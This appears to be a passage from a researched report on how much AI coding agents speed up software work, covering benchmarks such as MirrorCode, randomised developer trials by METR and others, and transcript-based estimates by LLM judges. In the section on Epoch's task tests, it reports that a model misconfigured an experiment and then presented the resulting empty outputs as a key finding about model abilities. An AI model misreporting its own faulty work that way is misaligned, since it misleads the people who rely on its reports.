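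Agents seem to be fastest on personal projects whose makers accept rough results. Luu used them to build a regex engine (which searches text for patterns), a faster version of a popular search tool, and a version of the Rust compiler that builds programs faster. Luu knew nothing about these subjects and thinks the projects would have taken a year or more without agents. With agents, they took a few hours of Luu's time. If a year is 2,000 working hours and the projects took four, the speed-up is 500x. Luu describes the quality as "works for me" and expects a smaller speed-up for a product that other people could use.

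### Why a known target speeds agents up

The Bun and GitHub rewrites started from a working program. The best test of how far agents get with that kind of help is MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In each task, an agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its code. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, encryption software and interpreters, which run code written in another language.

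The agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It can give the program any input and see the output, and it can run its own version against the example tests any number of times. It has no internet access. Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average, so an agent can't pass by storing the answers to the example tests. A solution counts only if its output matches the original's exactly on every test.

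In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of tools for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. It took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours, so by that estimate the agent was 5.7x to 49x faster. The run took almost no active human time, but a founder would first have to obtain a similar program to copy and a set of tests for it. The rebuilt version also failed one of 2,001 tests, on an obscure command, so it didn't solve the task under the benchmark's rule.

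When the benchmark came out, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. No model solved any of the largest tasks, and an attempt at one of them ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Models from a year earlier would have solved about 30% of the tasks.

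Newer models are probably much better. Luu had been testing agents by asking them to implement zstd, a widely used file compression method. GPT-6 Astra passed every test more than 99% of the time, for about $1 a run, so Luu had to switch to harder programs.

MirrorCode's targets are open-source, so the models had probably seen the original code in training, which may have inflated the scores. But the models rebuilt several programs for which Epoch's screening found no sign of memorisation, and failed on some where it did find signs. Many startup products also resemble existing public software, and their founders would benefit from the same familiarity.

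A working original helps because its designers have already decided what the program should do, the kind of work that took Google most of the year in Jaana Dogan's story. The agent can also find its own mistakes by comparing its output with the original's, so it can keep writing and fixing code for days without waiting for a person. With a good set of tests, many agents can work at once, each on a different failing test. At the end, the same tests replace much of the checking a person would otherwise do.

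Training probably plays a part too. AI companies improve models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers, which works best when software can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and suggests this kind of training as a reason.

Teams can also write their own target for agents to meet. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco, working with AI agents, built a digital signature service planned for a team of four. For each feature, an agent drafted a detailed specification that included tests, and the agents worked until the code passed them. The engineer supervised the business rules closely and let one agent write the routine code alone.

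The service took three sprints of three weeks instead of the planned six, a 2x speed-up in calendar time. One person did the work in 9 weeks, while the plan allowed 72 person-weeks, so the speed-up in labour was 8x. All 113 integration tests passed, and validation found one fault. The first sprint went largely on setup and specifications. The bank's standard measure of output rose 5.4x from the first sprint to the third, partly because the later work was of a kind that scores higher.

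The evidence has weaknesses. The study covers one project, the engineer was also one of the researchers, and the comparison is with a plan. The engineer had four years' experience with the bank's systems, which the study treats as essential. However, the work took place in August and September 2025, with much weaker models than today's.

A written target helps some models more than others. In an experiment by Naresh Jain, the cheap model GPT-6 Luna produced an acceptable version of a small service in 3 of 10 runs. With specifications and tests of how the service should behave, it succeeded in all 10, at about $0.27 a run. The stronger GPT-6 Sol did not measurably improve, and its cost rose from about $0.41 to $2.68 a run. AI Founders' *Your Coding Agent Is 70% Done and 26% Finished* (2026), which reports the result, notes that it covers only one new service. A strong model has little room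 to improve on an easy service, so the result is weak evidence about harder products.

### Work without a target

Epoch AI has tested models on the kind of work its own staff do, where there is no original to compare the results with. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements.

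Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch has now partly automated that work.

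In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a founder choosing between them on benchmarks alone would have missed the 17-point difference on this work. Epoch's tasks are mostly research and writing, but a startup also has to choose what to test, read the results correctly and design something people can understand.

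Co-Design Bench, a benchmark of ordinary coding requests, shows a similar pattern. It uses 273 requests from real sessions in which people asked an agent to change an app. For each request, experts wrote criteria for a finished result, which the agents couldn't see. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 69.9% of a task's criteria, but it met all of them on only 26.4% of tasks, according to AI Founders. It finished 41% of the tasks that came with a picture of the desired result and just under 18% of those that involved changing a larger codebase.

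The tasks have about 8.5 criteria each. If the agent had an independent 69.9% chance of meeting each one, it would finish only about 5% of tasks. It finished five times as many, so its failures must be concentrated in some tasks, where it misses several criteria.

Results on private company code are similar. Specific Labs, a firm that builds coding benchmarks, licensed code from real businesses for *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) and set ten tasks in areas such as billing, tax and moving customers between systems. The top model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Since the code isn't public, no model could have memorised the solutions.

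Passing tests doesn't guarantee that people will accept the code, either. In a METR study that AI Founders describes, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests that had all passed a benchmark's automated tests. They would have rejected about half, after METR adjusted for the 32% of human-written solutions they would also have rejected. The study dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better. A founder's test suite protects against the faults that someone thought to test for, but it may miss others.

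### What failures cost

When an agent fails, someone has to notice and do the work another way, so part of the saving disappears. Suppose a task takes *M* hours by hand. A person spends *q* hours writing instructions for the agent and checking its result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the person does the whole task by hand. The expected human time is

*q* + (1 − *p*)*M*

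and the speed-up is *M* divided by that. It is above 1x only if *q* is smaller than *pM*. For an eight-hour task that needs one hour of instructions and checking, an agent that succeeds half the time leaves an average of 1 + 4 = 5 hours, a speed-up of 1.6x.

The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however short *q* becomes. This is Amdahl's law again, with failed tasks in place of the work that AI cannot speed up.

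| Chance of success | *q* is one eighth of *M* | *q* is one hundredth of *M* | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.1x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 95% | 5.7x | 16.7x | 20x |
| 99% | 7.4x | 50x | 100x |

A 27-hour task for an agent with a 27-hour horizon is in the top row, where the gain is at most 2x. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, which allows a gain of at most 1.9x by the same formula. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which allows at most 4.8x, and on 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves OpenAI's models to users, which allows at most 1.3x. Large gains therefore need both high reliability and very little checking.

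The formula pessimistically assumes that a failed attempt saves no time. If the agent has done most of the job, as in MirrorCode's near misses, a person may need only a quarter of the manual time to finish it. In the eight-hour example, this cuts the expected time from 5 hours to 2 and raises the speed-up from 1.6x to 4x. But repairs can also take longer than starting again, especially when the person has to understand unfamiliar code first.

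Trying again can also help. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. But METR's data suggest that the chances aren't independent. On tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, three attempts raise the overall success rate from 50% to only 62.5%. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked, which takes almost no effort with a good test suite but a lot without one.

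A known target helps most with checking. If a reviewer can read 400 lines of code an hour, reading a program the size of gotree would take 40 hours. The low estimate for writing it by hand is 80 hours, so the reading alone would limit the speed-up to 2x even if the agent worked perfectly. That limit no longer applies if running 2,001 tests replaces the reading. Luu finds that the gap between what models can build and what they can effectively check without much help has been widening, so Luu's own projects get further from "it just works" with each better model.

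## What do randomised trials of developers find?

Most of the speed-ups described so far rest on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. In a randomised trial, researchers measure that time instead. They choose at random which developers may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results.

Without random assignment, people use AI for reasons that also affect their speed. Engineers who adopt coding agents early may be faster than their colleagues anyway, or may work on newer products. Comparing one engineer's work with and without an agent has a similar problem, because engineers give agents the tasks they expect agents to do well. Having an engineer do the same task both ways isn't a fair test either, because the second attempt would benefit from the first. With random assignment, neither group's tasks are harder on average, so the time taken by the group without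 AI is a fair estimate of how long the other group would have needed by hand.

One group can still get harder tasks by chance. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true average effect. An interval from 0.9x to 1.6x means the data are compatible with a small slowdown as well as a large gain. A randomised trial also measures only the average effect on the tasks people bring to it. An average of 1.2x can include a few tasks at 20x, and random assignment can't correct for tasks that people keep out.

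### GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023

The best-known early figure comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers and gave a random 45 of them GitHub Copilot, which at that time only completed code. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that took a browser's request as text and returned the right reply as text, without handling network traffic. Participants could see the 12 automated tests that decided when they had finished. They earned $160 for finishing within 30 minutes and as little as $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

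Thirty-five people in each group completed the task and the survey after it. The group with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the group without it took 161, a speed-up of 2.3x. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.3x to 9.1x, because individual times varied a lot. Four people without Copilot needed more than 300 minutes, but the result holds without their times. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

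Soon afterwards, three companies ran trials of Copilot on their own staff. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines the results for 4,867 developers. Microsoft gave Copilot to half of 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States, in September 2022. The consulting firm Accenture gave it to about 60% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia in July 2023. An electronics manufacturer, unnamed in the paper, gave it to 3,054 developers over two months, choosing at random which teams got it first.

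Using the tool was optional, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two more emails the following February raised the share to 42.5%. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would therefore understate the effect on users. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in their rates of use. For example, if the group with access finished 10% more tasks and its rate of use was 40 percentage points higher, the gain among users would be 10/0.4, or 25%.

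By this method, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week (1.26x). The standard error of 10.3 percentage points implies an interval of about 1.06x to 1.46x. A "task" here is a pull request. Microsoft's developers averaged fewer than one a week before the trial, with large swings from week to week, so the estimate is imprecise even with thousands of developers. Commits rose by 14%, too little to rule out chance. Less experienced developers gained more. The published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* adds that results varied from company to company.

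The 2.3x and 1.26x results may not conflict. The freelancers only coded, while the company developers also had meetings, email and reviews. If coding took 30% of their week, a 2.3x speed-up on coding would make them 1.2x as productive over the whole week.

Microsoft had to end its trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the group without Copilot had heard about AI tools and were asking for access. METR had a worse version of this problem three years later.

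### METR's early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR's researchers object that writing a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of code that the models saw in training. They also object to counting pull requests or lines of code, because AI can raise these counts without more work getting done. For example, a developer might write wordier code or split one pull request into two.

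They designed a trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 commits. The projects averaged ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards for contributions.

Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it, so AI couldn't influence how they had defined the job. They could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on the jobs where AI was allowed, and no generative AI on the rest. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5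 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. They sent the finished work for the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported their total hours. Most also recorded their screens.

The developers finished 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The jobs that allowed AI took 19% longer, a speed-up of 0.84x (interval 0.72x to 0.98x).

The raw averages look even worse for AI, at 34% more time. But the developers' own forecasts show that the coin had given the AI group slightly harder jobs. To correct for this, the researchers fitted an equation of roughly this form:

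log(time taken) = α + β × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0) + γ × log(forecast time without AI)

The third term accounts for the difficulty of the job, and β measures the effect of AI. The speed-up is *e* to the power of −β, so a β of 0.174 corresponds to the 19% increase in completion time.

### What the developers believed

Hardly anyone expected this result. The researchers described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them money for accurate predictions. They also asked the developers for estimates before and after the work.

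| | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 1.25x |
| Measured | 0.84x |

The developers' final belief was about 1.5 times the measured figure, even though that figure came from hours they had reported themselves, job by job. They forecast fairly well which jobs would take long, with a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which nobody can observe on a single job.

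Developers can also underestimate the gain. In the web server trial, Copilot users estimated a gain of 1.35x, but the measured gain was 2.3x. Programmers without Copilot, who had seen only a one-minute video of it, gave the same average estimate. Across the two trials, developers estimated their own gain at 1.25x when AI had slowed them down and 1.35x when it had more than doubled their speed. Two trials are too few to be sure of a pattern, but the estimates seem to reflect a general impression of AI more than a memory of the work.

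### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism about AI, which probably led them to use it where it didn't help. Another was how well they knew their projects. They slowed down more on jobs they knew well, and several said the AI could add little to their own experience. The AI was also less useful because the projects were large and complex, and because it lacked the unwritten knowledge that developers pick up over years, such as why a piece of code has an odd structure.

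The remaining explanation was that the AI was unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they kept. The researchers labelled 74 screen recordings, about 84 hours of work, in steps of roughly ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They were also idle somewhat more often.

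The most common objection is that the developers were new to the tools. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. But those who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They still list inexperience with the tools among the nine explanations for which their evidence is unclear, and the benefits may take longer to appear.

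The developers may also have done more on each job when AI was allowed, since they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. If the extra code was useful, the slowdown partly reflects better work. However, the developers who said they had expanded their jobs slowed down less than the others, and the quality of the pull requests seemed similar in the two groups. Many developers kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a longer job in return for an easier one.

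Other objections look weaker. Some developers said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, but they slowed down about as much as the rest. The researchers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. The evidence that AI slowed developers is still modest, because the study had only 16 of them and the confidence interval almost reaches 1x, which would mean no change. The interval does rule out a large average gain for these developers on this work.

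The researchers warned against applying the result to other settings, and said AI tools might still speed up work substantially on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The tools have also improved a lot since then. At the time, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core code for a task on these projects, but it left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules.

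### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 to find out how much had changed, as many developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which included 10 developers from the earlier one and 47 new ones. They brought more than 800 tasks from 143 open-source projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the earlier trial. The design was the same, but the pay fell to $50 an hour.

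| | Change in time with AI (interval) | Speed-up (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both intervals include zero, and METR calls its own data an unreliable signal. Posts online still claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, but that figure covers only the ten returning developers. Bowley (2026) corrects the claim in *METR's developer productivity research*.

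METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured, mainly because developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would be randomly barred from using it on half of their tasks. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The pay had also fallen to a third of what it had been, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

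Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, on which AI gives a 1.1x speed-up, and one 20-hour task, which AI cuts to 2 hours. The work would take 40 hours by hand. With AI it would take 20.2 hours, 18.2 for the small tasks and 2 for the large one, so the overall speed-up is 2.0x. If the developer keeps the large task out of the trial, the researchers measure 1.1x.

Agents also made it harder for developers to record their hours. If a developer runs two tasks at once for two hours and records two hours for each, the researchers count four hours of work instead of two. METR considers this a smaller problem than the missing tasks. Some developers said the quality of their work was different with AI, or that they picked tasks that suited AI, so the time saved may not match the value gained.

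### How much could the missing tasks hide?

A blogger analysed METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, a speed-up of 1.06x. If the missing tasks were the ones that AI speeds up most, the tasks in the data should show larger gains where developers expected larger savings.

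The speed-up was only slightly larger on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, at 1.14x compared with 1.05x on the others. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, so this gap may be exaggerated. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 1.33x.

TFD then makes a rough allowance for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that they resemble the high end of those observed. The result is about 1.25x, which TFD presents as deliberately generous, not as a best guess. But the calculation can't allow for missing tasks that are unlike any in the data, such as the 20-hour task that AI does in two hours.

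How much the tasks that developers held back could raise the overall speed-up depends on their share of the hours the work would take by hand. If AI gives 1.06x on the tasks in the trial and 10x on those held back, the overall speed-up is 1.4x when the held-back tasks make up 30% of the hours, and 1.9x when they make up half. If AI did the held-back tasks instantly, the overall speed-up would still be only 2.1x when they make up half of the hours, and they would have to make up at least 89% for it to reach 10x.

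That is hard to believe of the people who took part, since METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of tasks. It is easier to believe of some who refused, because the developers who rely most on agents were the most likely to do so. The second trial is therefore decent evidence that open-source developers who were still willing to work by hand in late 2025 didn't become several times faster on existing projects. It is very weak evidence about the heaviest users of agents, who include most of the founders making the largest claims.

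### New code and mature code

Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues review these results in *Vibe Coding* (2026) and suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the kind of code involved. They conjecture that AI speeds people up when they write new code, but helps less, or even slows them down, in a mature codebase.

| Trial | Code | Speed-up (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | One small new program | 2.3x (1.3x to 9.1x) |
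| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | Companies' own software | 1.26x (1.06x to 1.46x) |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Large, mature projects the developers knew well | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| METR from August 2025, returning developers | Open-source projects | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| METR from August 2025, new developers | Open-source projects, some of them smaller and newer | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

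The top three rows fit the conjecture well, as does the finding that METR's developers slowed down most on the jobs they knew best. In the last two rows, however, the new developers gained less than the returning developers, even though they came from a wider range of projects, including newer ones. The intervals are so wide that this could easily be chance, and the returning developers may have been more used to the tools. Still, this is the only comparison of the two kinds of project within one trial, and the result goes against the conjecture.

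The rows also differ in much besides the code. The tools improved from autocomplete to agents, and the freelancers were timed on a single task while the company trials counted pull requests per week. Michels and colleagues acknowledge that none of these studies was designed to compare new code with old. Across the research on coding assistants, Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity, of which a typical study uses about five. They conclude that the assistants can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for all settings.

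If the conjecture is right, a founder should expect the largest gains at the start and smaller ones as the product grows. A trial in which people build a small product from scratch would overstate the gain over a company's life, and METR's trials would understate the gain in its first months.

### Trials of agents

Some newer trials avoid the refusal problem by letting everyone use some kind of AI, so they measure how much a better tool adds.

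Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, which makes the coding agent OpenHands, recruited 20 experienced Copilot users who had not worked with agents. Each participant solved realistic tasks with both an agent and Copilot, in random order. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, according to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*. Among those who succeeded, active human time fell by roughly half. That may understate the gain, because participants finished some tasks, such as analysing data gathered from websites, only with the agent. Its average time therefore probably includes harder tasks.

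METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot with much stronger models. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a script for training a language model run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x over the older model.

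The pilot didn't measure how much faster either group was than people working by hand. Fable 5 would give a speed-up of about 3.6x if Opus 4.6 already gave 2x on this task, but only 2x if Opus 4.6 gave 1.1x. The task also had one clear score, the running time of the script, which suits agents well. The pilot is still useful because the gap between two models released within one year is larger than the whole effect of AI in most of the earlier trials.

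Other researchers have tested what people understand of the code that AI writes for them. In July 2026, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* on 54 computer science students who built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. About half, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

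The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements than those with the chatbot. Both groups then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. The agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average agent user scored below about 79% of the chatbot users. Beginners with the agent produced code as accurate as the experts', but understood less of it. Students who pasted in the task description or accepted every edit automatically also tended to score lower.

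All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their own website using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from code that met more of the requirements. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

How much this matters to startups depends on whether the agent is always available and able to make the next change. If it is, the founder may never need to know how the code works. If it gets stuck, as James Stryker's agents often did on the new core logic of DrawSolve, the founder has to repair code that nobody understands and loses some of the time saved earlier.

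A trial by Anthropic also suggests that people can learn less with AI without saving much time. In the trial, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library, some with AI help and some without, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The engineers with AI finished only marginally faster and scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, against 67% for the rest.

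The results are more encouraging for colleagues who inherit the code. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a two-phase experiment with 151 professional developers. In the first phase, AI cut the median time for a task by 30.7%, a speed-up of 1.4x. In the second, other developers extended the resulting code without AI. They were not significantly slower or worse on code that AI had helped to write than on the rest, so the time saved at the start wasn't lost later, at least over a single change.

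### Trials without published results

The largest trial so far took place at an Indian IT services firm in August 2026. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work without AI, with a weaker Claude model, or with a choice of models including the strongest of the three on offer. They expected about 5,000 to attend. Under the registered plan, each participant has two sessions of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks and hidden automated tests.

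The design deals with several of METR's difficulties. The firm withdrew employees' usual AI tools without notice, and participants learned their group only when they logged in, so they couldn't stay away to avoid working without AI. The tasks come from an internal program whose code has never been online. In one session participants get exact specifications, and in the other they get transcripts of interviews in which a non-technical colleague describes what is needed. If AI helps less with the transcripts, that would be direct evidence about the stage at which a startup works out what to build.

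Two choices will affect how to read the results. The researchers removed every task that the strongest model could solve at its first attempt, so the trial leaves out the work on which agents save the most time. They also included staff with no coding skills, but only in the groups with AI, and assumed these employees would score zero without it. That assumption is reasonable for people like Kostiantyn Vlasenko, who couldn't have built an app by hand, but the resulting comparison measures what AI makes possible, and readers can't calculate a speed-up from it.

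Anthropic is also running a randomised experiment that gives social scientists access to Claude Code, but has so far published only the survey that came before it. *Production with and by AI* (Conlon, 2026) probably comes closest to testing what founders claim. Its participants design a web game with a coding agent and try to sell it to other participants. The registry listed the experiment as ongoing in August, with an end date of September 30.

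## What can transcripts, activity logs and surveys show?

Many developers now refuse to work without AI, even when METR pays them to. Researchers can compare a new model with an older one, as METR did in its pilot, but that doesn't measure the gain over working by hand. They can also study the records people leave as they work, or ask people how much AI helps them. Records and surveys are cheaper than a trial, and both can include the tasks that developers held back from METR's second trial. But neither measures how long the work would have taken without AI, so that time has to be estimated.

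### Transcripts and LLM judges

A coding agent keeps a transcript of each session, with the person's messages, the agent's replies and the changes to the code. A language model acting as an LLM judge can read the transcript and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* applies this method to the use of Anthropic's chatbot in many kinds of work. Anthropic plans to track the estimates over time to complement lab studies, which cover narrow areas, and government statistics, which are coarse.

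Amy Deng of METR adapted the method to coding agents, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. Deng used GPT-4o to summarise the agent's side of each session while keeping the code changes. She then used GPT-5 to identify which requests in the shortened transcript had succeeded and to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same result.

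The instructions to GPT-5 reduced the risk of inflating the estimate by excluding failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced but an experienced engineer would not have. GPT-5 treated a request as successful if the user moved on to a new topic without complaint.

Deng measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed messages, then divided the judge's total by that time to get the day's speed-up. Twelve windows make two hours, so if the judge's total for doing the successful work by hand is nine hours, the speed-up is 4.5x.

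The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, allowing for day-to-day variation. They apply only to the hours people spent with Claude Code. METR's researcher who coded at 4x for half the day and sat in meetings for the other half had an overall speed-up of only 2.5x. The last column below shows the same calculation for each person, assuming an eight-hour day and no gain on the rest of their work.

| Staff member | Hours a day with Claude Code | Main agents running at once | Speed-up on that work | Speed-up over eight hours |
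|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 2.3 | 11.6x | (day longer than eight hours) |
| B | 4.1 | 1.5 | 6.3x | 3.7x |
| C | 3.9 | 1.4 | 5.1x | 3.0x |
| D | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.9x | 1.7x |
| E | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.3x | 1.9x |
| F | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.2x | 1.9x |
| G | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1x | 1.2x |

The median for the whole day is 1.9x, less than half of what several of these people get while using the agent. The figures exclude days without Claude Code and any help from chatbots or other coding agents.

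Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four members of staff estimated the time for 26 of their own sessions, and another estimated eight from the finished pull requests and bug reports. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. In an earlier test by Anthropic on software tasks, people's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's only 0.46 to 0.48. But Deng's 34 sessions are fewer than 1% of the total, and the human figures are guesses about work that nobody did by hand. Deng thinks the method can distinguish speed-ups of 1x, 10x and 100x, but not measure any of them precisely.

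### Why the ratio is an upper bound

Deng calls the ratio a "soft upper bound" on the true gain, partly because the judge tends to overestimate. It estimated more time than the human in most of the 34 cases. It usually counted a session as successful if the user left without complaining, and it assessed each session separately, so it could miss that one session had undone another's work. METR's staff also specialise in the tasks they do, so they would have needed less time than a general "experienced software engineer".

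Deng also asked several staff members, at the end of a working day, how many times faster Claude Code had made them. All their answers were lower than the method's estimates. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their own speed-up, so a method that gives even higher figures than self-reports probably overestimates the speed-up too.

The other problem is Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has reduced the effort they take. One staff member judged that 3.5 of 8 pull requests would not have existed without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours. If that work had no value, a measured 5x speed-up would fall to about 2.7x. It presumably had some value, so the gain would be between 2.7x and 5x.

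A few of staff member A's sessions had speed-ups above 100x, the closest this data comes to months becoming minutes. In the largest, at 196x, A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 tools against a written specification. The judge estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes, or about 13 hours, by hand, which implies that A spent about four minutes on it. The time can be shorter than ten minutes because Deng divided each ten-minute window among the sessions that A was using at the time.

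Four minutes is probably too short, since it leaves out any time A spent preparing the specification elsewhere. Someone working by hand would more likely have ruled out most of the 23 tools after a quick look, so thirteen hours is probably too long. Other sessions with very high speed-ups involved large pieces of code that followed a plan A had already written.

These extreme sessions don't explain A's high average, because the mean and median speed-ups across A's sessions were fairly close. A often had more than ten terminal windows open, wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, and let agents run alone for one to three hours or more. Deng therefore suspects that METR's trials, in which developers worked on one job at a time, understate what agents can do for people who work like this. With seven people, though, it is hard to tell whether running more agents raises the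 speed-up or whether A had work that suited running many agents.

### Pull requests in OpenAI's Codex repository

Few outsiders can see a company's transcripts, but anyone can read the code of an open-source project. Epoch AI used LLM judges to analyze the public repository of OpenAI's Codex, which stores the program's code and its history. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged into the main program between April 2025 and June 2026. About 500 accounts contributed, and the analysis focuses on 41 core contributors with permission to change the code directly.

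Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read every pull request's description, its commit messages and a sample of the changed code. Each model then estimated how many hours one experienced engineer who already knew the code would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates. If a pull request contained commits from several days, Epoch AI split the hours equally among those days. It then added up the hours for each contributor on each day.

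Unlike Deng, Epoch AI didn't know how long the engineers had worked, so it couldn't calculate a speed-up. Instead, it counted the days on which a contributor produced more work than a person could do by hand in 24 hours.

| Quarter | Days with contributions | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
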